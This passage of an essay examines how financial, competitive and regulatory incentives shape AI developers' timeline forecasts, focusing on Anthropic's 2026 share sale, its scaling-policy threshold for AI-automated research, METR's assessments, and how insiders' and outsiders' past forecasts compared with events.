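The Georgia reactors show how much of the original error had other causes. They entered service in July 2023 and April 2024, about seven years after the first announced dates, and no court has convicted anyone of lying about them. In early 2016 the Georgia owners were also promising 2019 and 2020, so a correction as large as Bechtel's would still have been about two years too early for each reactor. Westinghouse's bankruptcy in 2017 and the pandemic caused some of the later delay, and few reviewers would have predicted either. But a forecast that started from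 how long similar projects took, as Kahneman and Tversky advised, would have allowed for some disruption. Bechtel's engineers, who had no tax credits at stake, instead started from the builders' schedule and adjusted it.

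## What forecasters inside AI developers gain or lose by a forecast

Many of the best-known forecasts of advanced AI come from people who run the companies building it, or who work there and own shares. These insiders face several rewards at once, some favouring an early date and others a late one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has left the fullest public record, because in October 2026 it filed to sell shares to the public for the first time. Companies that do this must describe their business and its risks to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of share sales.

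### Shares and fundraising

On 10 November Anthropic set a price range of $70 to $78 a share for its initial public offering. The sale would raise up to $64.4 billion for the company and selling shareholders, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). At the top of the range, Anthropic would be worth about $1.02 trillion. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owns or controls 245 million shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year*. Those shares would be worth $17–19 billion within the price range, and each 1% rise in the share price would add about $180 million.

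A forecast that powerful AI will arrive soon should raise Anthropic's share price if investors expect Anthropic to be the company selling it. The effect isn't certain, because investors who expect powerful AI soon may also expect rivals to have it or governments to intervene.

Anthropic's spending makes an early forecast date more useful to the company. It had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, and much of the rest extends as far as 2045. Investors who thought AI would improve slowly might doubt that customers will pay for so much computing power.

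A shareholder can also profit from a forecast long before anyone can check it. Forecasting sites award points only once the answer is known, but a share price rises as soon as buyers start to expect the predicted event. A shareholder who sells at that point keeps the gain even if the predicted date turns out to be wrong.

Few employees can move the share price this way. A junior engineer may own enough shares to retire on, but the engineer's answer to a survey about timelines won't change their value. The engineer may still hope for an early date, and if someone pays for accuracy, would have a reason to hedge by forecasting a later one. We should therefore expect strategic misreporting mainly in executives' public statements, while motivated belief could occur anywhere in the company.

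The founders will also depend less on shareholders' approval than most executives do. A single special share gives the seven of them 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that they will largely run the company indefinitely. A founder who pushed a forecast back by ten years would probably lose money but keep their job.

### Releases, rivals and recruits

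Anthropic's income depends on releasing better models quickly. In a draft of the prospectus for its share sale, the company said that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, according to the Indian Express article *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The whole company is therefore rewarded for speed, and speed pay shortened people's predictions in most of the experiments.

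Anthropic's longer-term plan has a similar effect. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the core plan is "closing the loop", or building AI that can develop its own successors. On this reading, Anthropic also claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. An employee who privately thinks such AI is 30 years away must also think the company's plan will fail. That is uncomfortable to believe about one's own job, so employees have a motive to find reasons for a nearer date.

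Rivalry can lead AI developers to publish earlier dates or none at all. An early date may persuade a smaller competitor to give up, as announcing software before it exists can. But a precise forecast can show competitors which methods are working. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data for a study it published in November 2026. Anthropic removed forecasts of future models' performance from the published version, saying its redactions covered information that could speed up other developers. Outsiders therefore hear the general claims but not the forecasts behind them.

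A diagram in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* dates each past stage of AI's use in its own development, from people writing all the code to agents writing whole files. The final stage, in which Claude continuously improves itself, is labeled "20XX?". The diagram presents this stage as coming but gives no specific year that could turn out to be wrong.

Recruiting probably favours early dates too. A researcher may prefer to join a company that expects to build something historic within three years, and shares are more attractive as pay if the company will soon be worth much more. People who doubt the date are less likely to apply, which strengthens the selection that O hEigeartaigh described.

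### Regulation

A developer that wants governments to act on AI benefits from saying that powerful AI is near, while one that wants to avoid regulation does better to say it is far off. According to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*, Amodei opposed a proposed ten-year ban on regulating AI in 2025 and called for controls on chip exports to China, and around the same time he was predicting that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs.

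In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow its improvement of AI models. The call conflicts less than it might seem to with the interests of someone about to sell shares. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry and doesn't intend to slow down alone. A rule that binds every developer would hurt Anthropic much less than slowing down alone would, and it might even protect a company already near the front. Kersting's complaint that executives who warn of danger make the public dependent on them also applies here. None of this shows that the warning was insincere, since someone who truly feared fast progress would also want everyone to slow down together.

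### A safety threshold that depends on a forecast

Some AI developers have safety policies that commit them to extra precautions once their AI reaches a stated level. Anthropic wrote its original 2023 policy around such "if-then" commitments. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI capabilities improving twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and automated research could plausibly explain much of the difference.

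Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily double the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and three times the efficiency, for a nine-fold gain. Doubling the pace would mean fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

A forecast can oblige the company to act, because expecting the doubling is enough. If Anthropic expects it, the company plans to log and analyse all its critical AI development work, attempt ambitious security projects and test its models' alignment systematically. It would also publish reports on the results for at least one outside expert to review. These steps take money, computing power and staff time, so this stake, more clearly than the others, gives the company a reason to expect slower progress or put off deciding.

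The effect is probably modest. An earlier version of the policy committed Anthropic to reducing its risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. In 2026 the company separated its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. Because its duties are now lighter, Anthropic has less reason to deny that it has met the threshold, but declaring it met is also weaker evidence of the company's confidence.

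Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three successive versions of the paragraph on this threshold in Anthropic's filing. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and said it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. On 2 November it admitted that it had previously failed to notice one in time, and said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold. It based this judgement on how fast it was progressing overall and on the models it expected to build, not on anything it had seen its current models do.

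The day before, in the technical document accompanying Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said it didn't think the model had met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the pace of improvement across models. But readers can't judge the forecast, because the company didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

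Outside evidence pointed the same way. Five days before the declaration, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought after reading the study that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. At least one well-informed outsider therefore went further than the company, the opposite of what one would expect if Anthropic were exaggerating.

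Anthropic's previous assessment had come very close to the threshold. In August the company reported that AI had sped up its progress by less than a factor of 2. By METR's calculation, the figures in the unpublished version of that report imply a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would be a 76-fold gain instead of an 81-fold one. With an estimate this close, even a slight preference for one answer could decide the result. Still, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by July, so the August judgement wasn't obviously slanted.

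The wording changed within 15 days, perhaps because Anthropic reassessed the evidence. SEC staff may also have asked for more, since they can ask companies to substantiate claims or say more about risks, although National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* cautions that not every revision results from such a request. Or the company's lawyers may have worried that investors would sue over an omission. Cautious readers can take the sentence as a warning about a technology that may become hard to control, while a buyer who wants Anthropic to close the loop can take it as good news.

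### What a company may forecast in a first share sale

US securities law lets investors sue over untrue statements of important facts and over omissions that make a statement misleading. Forecasts are hard to judge by this standard because nobody knows yet whether they are true. In 1995 Congress therefore gave companies some protection, known as a safe harbor. The U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements* covers financial projections and product plans, so a launch date would normally be covered.

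A company covered by the safe harbor isn't liable in a private lawsuit over a forecast if it labels the forecast as one and adds meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong, or if the plaintiff can't prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false or misleading. The safe harbor also creates no duty to update an outdated forecast.

But the safe harbor doesn't cover statements made in connection with a first public offering, or companies that don't yet have to report regularly to the SEC. Anthropic's forecasts in its October and November filings therefore lacked this protection. Companies in this position can still rely on SEC rules that protect forecasts made in good faith and with a reasonable basis. The law firm Venable, in *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), also describes a doctrine under which courts excuse forecasts that come with enough cautionary language, provided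 that the company didn't intend to deceive. Both private and public companies can use this doctrine.

These weaker protections seem to discourage forecasting more than they improve it. Amanda Rose, a law professor, told the SEC that excluding first offerings from the safe harbor prevents nearly all public projections by management and harms reasonable investors. A company that fears lawsuits over a missed date can pad its forecast, but it can protect itself completely by not naming a date. A prospectus is therefore a poor place to look for an insider's median date, though lawyers have usually reviewed what it does contain.

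Executives can't easily make up for this in interviews, because "gun-jumping" rules prohibit certain communications while a company is going public. Insurance Journal's *SEC Chairman Eyes 'Gun-Jumping' Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs* (2026) reports that the SEC's chairman wants to reform these rules, which are more than 20 years old. The current rules still leave some room to speak. Amodei published the call for a slowdown in September, three months after Anthropic confidentially submitted its first draft to the SEC.

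Forecasts made after a company goes public can qualify for the full safe harbor. An executive who sincerely expects powerful AI in 2028 and is wrong by a decade would face little risk from an investor's lawsuit. An executive who publicly forecasts 2028 but privately expects 2038 would face more, particularly if an internal document gives the later date, as one did at the South Carolina reactors. The law can therefore punish some strategic misreporting, but it does almost nothing about motivated belief.

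### Betting on one's own employer

Prediction markets could pay insiders directly for accuracy. An employee who knows that a model is almost ready can buy contracts that pay out on its release while they are cheap, and outsiders would learn from the rising price. Hanson's case for betting markets depends on informed people trading, but employers and courts increasingly treat such trading as theft of information.

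OpenAI fired an employee for insider trading on prediction markets, according to the Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. Fidji Simo, who runs the company's applications business, told staff that the person had used confidential information in connection with outside prediction markets. There may have been other cases. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* describes an analysis by the data company Unusual Whales, which flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts, including bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. The accounts are pseudonymous, so some may belong to outsiders who guessed well.

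Employers' rules on betting in prediction markets vary a good deal. Semafor contacted more than 100 companies, banks and other firms in early 2026 for *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) and found that few had explicit rules. OpenAI prohibits employees from using its confidential information for personal gain, including in prediction markets. Bank of America restricts bets on certain subjects, including particular companies, according to Reuters' *Wall Street banks rule on staff betting on prediction markets, sources say*. Apple introduced restrictions in November, according to AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026). A ban on using confidential information is harder to apply to timeline forecasts than a ban on betting on a subject, because an engineer who bets on AGI by 2030 can hardly separate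 a general opinion from what they learned at work.

Prosecutors have also brought criminal cases, including one against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer who allegedly made more than $1 million on the betting site Polymarket by using inside information about what people were searching for (ABC News, *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information*, 2026). Spagnuolo asked a court in September to dismiss the charges and says he was just gambling (Slashdot, *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling*, 2026).

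In October, a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss a case against a soldier accused of betting on a secret military operation in Venezuela. The judge held that commodity trading law covers trades that use misappropriated information, according to Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026). The judge left for trial whether such bets are the kind of contract the law regulates. The case concerned government secrets, but the reasoning would probably extend to an AI developer's secrets.

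These rules make sense because bets can reveal a company's plans to its competitors, and staff who bet on a release date might be able to delay the release. An internal market like Google's, with play money and small prizes, would avoid most of these problems while still rewarding accuracy. But the public would see its prices only if the company chose to publish them.

### How the stakes compare with the experiments

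The table pairs each stake with the experimental reward it most resembles. Nobody has measured how most of these stakes affect forecasts inside an AI developer, so the directions shown are inferred from the incentives described above.

| Stake | Date given in public | Date believed in private | Closest scheme in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | Earlier, mainly from executives | Earlier, through hope | The hedge, as with the dice bonus, but only if someone pays for accuracy |
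| Fundraising | Earlier in interviews, vague in filings | Little direct effect | None; closest to the consultant whose clients pay for exciting forecasts |
| Frequent releases | Earlier | Earlier | Speed pay |
| Rivalry | Earlier to discourage competitors, or no date to keep secrets | Little direct effect | A contest, if executives compete for attention |
| Recruiting | Earlier | Earlier, because believers join | A contest for talent, judged on promise instead of accuracy |
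| Regulation | Earlier to win rules, later to avoid them | Little direct effect | None |
| Safety threshold | Later | Later, or a reluctance to decide | None; the reverse of the consultant, because a higher figure costs money |
| Prediction markets | Usually none, because bets are pseudonymous | More accurate | Accuracy pay, which employers often forbid |

Most of these stakes favour an early public date, and only the safety threshold clearly favours a late one. But counting the rows is a poor way to judge the stakes' combined effect, because they differ enormously in size.

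The sums are also far larger than any in the experiments, where even the students in Nairobi could win only a little over a month's income. It is hard to guess how gaining $180 million for each percentage point on a share price would affect a forecast. The money might outweigh every other motive, or it might matter less than expected, because someone who already has $17 billion may care more about being remembered as right.

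Researchers also knew exactly when a participant had finished ticking letters, whereas insiders often forecast something vague. Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI" would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to infer part of what would count, because the company's descriptions left important points unclear. It settled on AI that could, among other things, fully or almost fully automate AI research. A forecaster whose terms are this loose can argue after the date has passed that the prediction came true, or nearly did. That makes it less risky to name an early date, and it makes accuracy pay almost impossible to calculate.

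In the Sydney study, a participant who had estimated too long a time could make the estimate come true by waiting. A single engineer can't delay a new generation of AI, and thousands of people at several companies share the credit or blame for when it arrives. Executives have more control over their own company's next model, but much less over when the first company reaches AGI.

Insiders also speak to several audiences at once. In theories of reputation like Ottaviani and Sørensen's, a forecaster faces a single market that judges how well informed they are. An AI executive's investors, regulators, job applicants, customers and competitors all hear the same interview. About 80 of the 261 pages in the main text of Anthropic's draft prospectus described risks, and 48 described the business. The company has to attract investors while disclosing enough risk that they can't complain later. One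 way to do both is to make a definite forecast about the direction of progress while staying vague about the date.

Hardly anyone inside a developer earns more by being accurate. Staff surveys might come closest to private beliefs, because ordinary employees have little to gain from misreporting. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised a survey that Anthropic had used to support its February 2026 risk report, citing the small sample, the coarse questions and the way the company had framed them. The review also noted earlier evidence that people struggle to give calibrated answers to surveys of this kind.

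### Exaggeration or a costly bet

The main argument that insiders exaggerate is that they benefit from early forecasts. An early date helps to sell shares, attract staff and justify commitments of $900.9 billion, and the speaker often receives these benefits before the date passes. The promoters Flyvbjerg studied had the same reasons to understate schedules, and some admitted doing it. Insiders also seem to adjust their message for the audience. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic tried to sound like a normal company in the prospectus and played down the danger of its technology, although its executives speak freely about that danger elsewhere.

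The opposite argument is that insiders have taken risks based on their forecasts. Someone who took a job at an AI company years ago because they expected AGI soon has already made a large bet on that forecast. Amodei told Big Technology in 2025 that he was "one of the most bullish" about rapid progress and wanted to say so more publicly as the systems became more powerful. A company that forecasts a date as near as early 2027 will be proved right or wrong while people still remember the prediction. Anthropic's spending is also a bet, since a developer that expected slow progress would be reckless to order computing power on this scale. But these commitments show only that the company expects enormous demand, which could come from AI well short of AGI.

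Some insiders have made statements that appear to go against their employer's interests. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* describes an Anthropic researcher who resigned while lawyers were preparing the share sale, warning that AI developers are "gambling with our lives". A colleague then put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10%. Neither statement looks like an attempt to raise the share price. But the people who most fear AI often expect it soonest, so such statements can coexist with early forecasts. They are better evidence that insiders are sincere than that early dates are sound.

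How much a wrong forecast hurts the forecaster depends on whether they still have something to lose when the predicted date arrives. A founder who keeps every share until 2030 suffers if powerful AI hasn't arrived by then, but one who sells most of them in 2027 largely avoids that loss. A researcher with a good reputation can usually find another job even if the prediction was wrong. Outsiders could learn something from whether executives sell their shares soon after naming early dates, although people also sell to spread their risk or to give money away.

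Even when forecasters stand to lose by making a forecast, it shows only that they believe it. Much of the optimism about deadlines at Google also seems to have been sincere, and it was still badly wrong.

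## How insiders' AI forecasts compare with outsiders' and with events

If owning shares and recruiting pull people who work at AI companies toward early dates, they should give earlier dates than other experts. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, has asked both groups the same questions since the summer of 2025. It found hardly any difference between them, although the leaders of AI companies gave much earlier dates than either group.

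### Industry staff, academics and trained forecasters

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) answers a new set of questions roughly every month. Murphy and colleagues report on the first three surveys, which 339 experts answered: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people from policy organisations. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also took part. LEAP pays experts about $167 a survey, plus rewards based on proper scoring rules, which give them some reason to report what they believe.

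The differences between the four kinds of expert were small and rarely statistically significant. Superforecasters expected slightly less progress than the experts, and the public expected less than both.

This counts against a large effect of working in industry, but the industry group represents insiders only roughly. Only 20 of its 76 members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Staff of the top AI labs were also less likely to answer, making up 18% of the people LEAP invited but 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues gave the lab staff's answers extra weight, and the results barely changed. But weighting can't recover the views of people who didn't respond, who may hold the most shares or know the most secrets.

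*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a later study by the institute and several universities, has a similar limitation. It can't isolate people with a financial stake because it puts people who work in the AI industry and people who work on AI policy in one group. Its 2026 summary counts 52 people in that group, 69 economists, 38 forecasters with strong records, and 401 people from the general public.

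The large surveys of people who publish at AI conferences offered flat payments, regardless of accuracy. The 2023 survey that produced the median of 2047 had 2,778 respondents. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) combined the forecasts of 352 researchers surveyed in 2016, giving machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task within 45 years, or by about 2061. Respondents from Asia put that date 30 years away, and those from North America put it 74 years away. With a gap that large between continents, a shift of a few years caused by an employer would be hard to detect.

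LEAP asked about AGI in April and May 2026, defining it as a commercial system that beats nine out of ten professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert thought there was an 80% chance that most panelists would agree such a system existed before 2100. If it did arrive by then, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

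Those dates leave out the 20% chance that no such system arrives this century. With that included, the experts' figures imply about a 40% chance of such a system by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts even odds at around 2057.

Murphy and colleagues report that company leaders, by contrast, had forecast human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The large gap is therefore between a few executives and nearly everyone else, including many people in their own industry. Some of that gap comes from the executives' looser definitions, since by "AGI" they rarely mean the system defined in LEAP.

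People often compare executives' claims with a LEAP figure that is easy to misread. Murphy and colleagues report that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, the scenario closest to some of those claims. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the wording of the question, which asked what panelists would say in 2030. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid could also answer 23%.

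### The executives' dates

The table lists ten dated forecasts by five executives or their companies. Altman runs OpenAI, Hassabis and Legg co-founded DeepMind (now part of Google), and Musk runs Tesla and founded the AI company xAI.

| Who and when | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, 2011 | Even chance of human-level AI by 2028 | Open |
| Elon Musk, 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Missed |
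| Musk, 2020 | AI vastly smarter than humans in under five years | Missed |
| Dario Amodei, August 2023 | In two or three years, AI could seem like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation | Broadly right |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than any human, probably by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman, September 2024 | Superintelligence possible in "a few thousand days" | Open until the 2030s |
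| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code in three to six months | Missed for the industry as a whole |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | Open for a few more months |
| Demis Hassabis, May 2025 | AGI just after 2030 | Open |
| Altman, June 2025 | Systems that can work out novel insights, likely in 2026 | Right |

Musk's forecasts have been the least accurate, and every date he gave that has passed was too early. By May 2026, the best model METR had tested could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person about three hours, so it was not smarter than everybody at everything.

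Altman's forecast for 2026 held up well. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez points out that AI is now solving Millennium Prize Problems. Amodei's forecast about code got the direction right but the date wrong. He later said it had come true inside Anthropic, but a month after the forecast Google had put AI's share of its code at well over 30%.

Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI is the most interesting one still open because it describes a system as capable as a Nobel laureate in most fields and able to work on its own for long periods. In mathematics, that description now looks close to the truth. But METR wrote in November 2026 that AI couldn't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic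 researchers did describe early signs that AI soon might.

These ten forecasts are a poor sample for judging executives as a group. They are well known partly because people repeated them, and people are more likely to repeat dramatic predictions than cautious ones. Most of the statements about human-level or superhuman AI can't yet be proved wrong, either because the date hasn't arrived or because "a few thousand days" doesn't set a clear deadline. Nobody appears to have collected every dated forecast by AI executives and scored them all.

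### Paid outsiders who expected too little

Forecasters who owned no shares in AI companies and could win money for accuracy have mostly made the opposite mistake. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind, with cash prizes for predicting the best AI scores on four tests each June. Two of the tests were MATH, a set of school competition problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

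The forecasters expected the best MATH score in June 2022 to be 12.7%, but it was 50.3%. Their forecast for June 2025 was 52%, which Steinhardt, an expert in the field, had thought surprisingly high, and AI almost reached it three years early. They were nearly right about video recognition, and they expected too much progress in making image classifiers resist deliberately misleading pictures. The forecasts they revised in 2022 were much closer to the 2023 results.

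Later forecasters, with the experience of 2022 to learn from, also underestimated AI's test scores.

| Question | Forecasters | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best MATH score, June 2022 | Hypermind contestants, 2021 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Best MMLU score, June 2022 | Hypermind contestants, 2021 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2035 | July 2025 |
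| The same | AI and risk specialists, 2022 | 2030 | July 2025 |
| Score on a hard coding test | LEAP experts, late 2025 | 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Length of software task AI completes with 80% reliability | LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

The 2022 forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, for which the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Both groups underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and a reading test called QuaLITY. Superforecasters gave the actual results on those tests and the Olympiad an average probability of about 10%, and experts gave them about 25%. The same participants overestimated progress on green hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

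The coding result in the table is less dramatic than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* treats the forecast as a substantial underestimate, but a reader commented that the test had only 15 problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had together solved three, though none had solved more than one.

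On the task-length question, the experts may have gone wrong by assuming that progress would continue at its long-run average pace. The figure stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so their forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of the year implies a doubling about every seven months, the pace METR had measured from 2019 to early 2025. Since 2024, the figure had doubled closer to every four months, which would give more than six hours. Kahneman and Tversky recommend starting from the long-run average, which works well for railways but gives dates that are too late when the pace is increasing.

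The timing of payment can't explain these errors. For most of the questions, forecasters had to predict a score on a fixed day, so they didn't have the incentive to name early dates that Hoga and Lehmann found for events that can happen on any day. And paying for accuracy didn't make the forecasters accurate, just as offering the students in Nairobi a month's income didn't enable them to solve reasoning problems.

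Test scores are narrow evidence, however. A forecaster can underestimate an exam result and still be right that companies will take decades to replace their accountants. LEAP's 2050 date concerns almost every office job, and the errors in the table show only that the panel expected one of the necessary capabilities to arrive later than it did.

Among panel members who took both the first survey and the one in spring 2026, superforecasters raised their ratings of AI's likely impact by 2040 more than experts did, by 0.39 points compared with 0.20 on a ten-point scale. The superforecasters had started with lower ratings.

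Outsiders can have stakes too. Good Judgment, which recruits superforecasters and sells their forecasts, objected in February 2026 to the institute's blog post about a LEAP survey on when AI would beat superforecasters. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that the full report is more nuanced than the post. Good Judgment may be right, but it also has a commercial interest in a later date.

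### Anthropic's understated acceleration

Insiders do not always describe their progress in the most impressive terms they could defend. In August 2026, Anthropic published a *Risk Report* that assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's own research and described the speed-up as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2".

A private version was less definite. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read both versions, judged that the public one understated the acceleration overall. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible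 that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's public statement was literally true, since METR calculated 1.97 from the private figures. But the statement left out the company's doubt, so readers would have concluded that Anthropic was further from its threshold than it believed. This fits the incentive created by the threshold, since crossing it commits Anthropic to expensive precautions, but the coming share sale would have given the company a reason to prefer the faster figure. Anthropic also invited METR in and allowed it to publish the criticism, which suggests caution or careless drafting at least as much as a wish to mislead.

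The case is about the current pace of research rather than a date, but it matters for timelines because anyone forecasting AGI needs to know how fast AI is improving, and outsiders had been given too low a figure.

From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined internal training data and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff. It takes donations and refuses payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access to models and let it use them for free. Its main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on the index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

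There are good reasons to doubt the exact figure:

- Changing one assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed moves the estimate anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those versions fit the data about equally well.
- The philosopher Toby Ord argues that one model came from an unusually large training run, which brings a one-off jump. Allowing for that cuts the speed-up to about 1.4.
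- The index covers tasks that are easy to grade, and messier work may not have sped up as much.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of the conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

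Several well-informed outsiders had expected much less. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had predicted that AI would speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Rodriguez reports that Greenblatt now says this was seriously wrong. METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either, according to Mowshowitz, who asks why people were surprised. Insiders had been saying for months that what they saw at work pointed to short timelines, and listeners had discounted these claims.

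### People close to the work who claimed too much

People who know their work well can still overestimate how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR studied 16 experienced software developers who each supplied real tasks from projects they had worked on for years. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* ("Does AI really make coding faster?") reports that the developers expected the tools to save them 24% of their time. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards still believed it had made them 20% faster.

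Economists and machine-learning experts whom METR consulted had also predicted time savings of nearly 40%. None of these people were selling AI tools, so the study shows that people can be sincerely and badly wrong, even after using the tools themselves. It tested tools that are now old, and METR has struggled to repeat it because developers have become unwilling to do some of their tasks without AI. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) covers the newer data.

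Anthropic's staff have reported even larger gains. In October 2026, those using the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was roughly double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR estimated that the company's progress had sped up by a factor of about 2.

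The two figures can both be right. Suppose half the time in a research project goes to work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half to waiting for training runs, which AI doesn't shorten. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12 of the time it took before, so it runs about 1.8 times as fast. But nobody has confirmed the 12-fold speedup by timing the work, and the developers in METR's trial were wrong even about whether they had sped up. An employee who extrapolates from their own working day could easily forecast too early a date for the whole field.

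In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had only found existing solutions in the literature, and Weil withdrew the claim. Hassabis, a rival, called it embarrassing. The claim was false when Weil made it, but within a year AI was solving harder problems than those.

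Geoffrey Hinton made a larger mistake. In 2016, while working part-time at Google, he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still need radiologists. AI has become good at reading many kinds of scan, but radiologists do much more than read scans, and hospitals adopt new methods slowly. Musk's robotaxis met similar obstacles. Several of the insiders' worst misses were about the use of AI in the physical world or in regulated professions, while the outsiders' worst misses were about how well AI would do on tests.

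### Testing reward, selection and knowledge

Insiders may forecast early dates because they are rewarded for doing so, because people who already expect early dates are more likely to become insiders, or because they know more than outsiders. Comparing what people said before they joined, after they left, and when they were anonymous should help show which of these explanations apply.

Legg is the clearest example of a forecaster whose view came before his financial stake, so his shares can't have caused it. In December 2009, the year before DeepMind's founding, he gave 2028 as the average of a range of possible dates for human-level AI. He gave 2028 as the date by which it had a 50% chance of arriving in 2011, when he was the founder of a small start-up, and again in 2023, when he was a wealthy Google executive. His case does suffer from hindsight, because we remember the founder whose company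 survived and have mostly forgotten people who founded AI companies in 2009 expecting human-level AI by 2015.

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's survey of 170 people in 2012 and 2013 provides a little evidence about groups. Attendees of conferences specifically about AGI gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of human-level AI, while a group drawn from the 100 most-cited AI researchers gave 2050. Hardly anyone at those conferences was getting rich from AGI, so the gap probably arose because people who expected AGI sooner were more likely to attend. It could also be chance, since only 29 of the most-cited researchers replied.

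In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took almost forty years. They were academics with no financial stake in a chess computer, but they were trying to establish a new field.

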